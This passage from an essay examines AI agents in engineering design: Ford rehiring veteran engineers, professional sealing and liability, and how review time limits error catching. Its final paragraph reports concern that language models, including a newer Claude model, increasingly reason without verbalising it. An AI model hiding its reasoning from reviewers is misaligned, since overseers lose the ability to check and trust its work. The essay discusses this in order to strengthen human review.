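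Prevatt says this change began before AI, with codes and software that reward correct procedure. He cites informal conversations with senior engineers but no measurements of junior engineers' judgment. He wrote the article with the help of a language model, which he says illustrates the tension.

Routine work may also be an inefficient way to learn. The senior engineer in Oregon who judged the rafters sufficient got his confidence from a single laboratory visit. A firm that hands calculations to agents could use some of the time it saves for demonstrations, site visits and reviews of old projects. It would have to set that time aside deliberately, because clients don't pay for these activities.

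Ford is often cited as proof that a company can't do without its veterans. Bloomberg reported in the summer of 2026 that the carmaker had hired 350 experienced engineers, including some former employees, after AI fell short of its quality targets. Rosenholtz, in *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*, quotes Charles Poon, Ford's vice president for vehicle hardware engineering, as saying the company mistakenly thought that introducing AI and "ingesting the design requirements that we had" would produce a high-quality product. Poon added that Ford had paid too little attention to its most knowledgeable engineers.

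Ford hired the engineers over three years, some of them from suppliers, according to *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026). The engineers train junior staff, reprogram AI tools and run mandatory weekly design reviews to look for likely failures. Shaw describes the case as Ford trying to replace people with AI and then hiring them back. But in a statement to Rosenholtz's publication, Ford said it added the specialists "through internal promotions or new talent", so some of them had never left. Neither article establishes that AI had replaced the ones who returned.

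Ford rose from tenth to first among mainstream brands in an annual survey of new-car quality, but the ranking doesn't show how much the veterans contributed, because the company also reorganized its engineering and manufacturing teams in 2023 and installed AI cameras that inspect parts on the assembly line. Ford still expects more than $1 billion in warranty and material costs from recalls this year. Poon's admission is more informative than the ranking because it is specifically about design requirements and reflects badly on his own company.

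In November 2026 the Chartered Institution of Building Services Engineers (CIBSE), whose members design systems such as heating, ventilation and lighting, issued a position statement on responsible AI. Traviss (2026) reported in *CIBSE publishes position statement on responsible AI in building engineering* that it covers opportunities for the sector as well as risks and safeguards. A position statement can guide an institution's members, but it doesn't change who is legally liable for a design.

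### What an engineer's approval adds

An engineer who seals a drawing accepts responsibility for it, even if someone else did the calculations. The ethics code of the US National Society of Professional Engineers forbids engineers to sign plans not prepared under their direction and control. Directing a human assistant usually involves regular conversations during the work. An engineer who writes a brief for an agent and sees only the finished drawings has directed much less of the work.

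When a person approves an agent's design, anyone harmed by it can hold that person to account, which gives the approver a strong reason to look for faults. The approver may also know something the agent didn't, such as that the tenants hang signs from canopies. But signing a design doesn't by itself make it safer, as the Hyatt Regency collapse showed.

How reliable an approval is depends on how much time the reviewer has. Suppose an agent produces 40 designs a day and 5 percent have a serious fault. An engineer with eight hours can spend 12 minutes on each. If a review that short catches 30 percent of the faults, 3.5 percent of all designs will be approved with a serious fault (5 × 0.7). If the agent produced only eight designs a day, the engineer could spend an hour on each. If that caught 80 percent of the faults, the figure would fall to 1 percent (5 × 0.2).

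Someone who designs a beam also learns what nearly went wrong and which assumption decided the result. A reviewer has to get this from the record, which can be more complete for an agent than for a human designer because software can save every draft. The agent's written reasoning may be less dependable. Lindsey reports growing concern that models do more of their thinking without putting it into words, and that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. The reviewer therefore shouldn't rely on the agent's explanation alone. For the canopy, that means choosing the loads before seeing the agent's figures, working out the bending moment by hand and asking what would happen if the main assumptions were wrong. The reviewer also needs enough time for these checks and the authority to reject the design. A firm that can't provide both should have the agent produce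 fewer designs.
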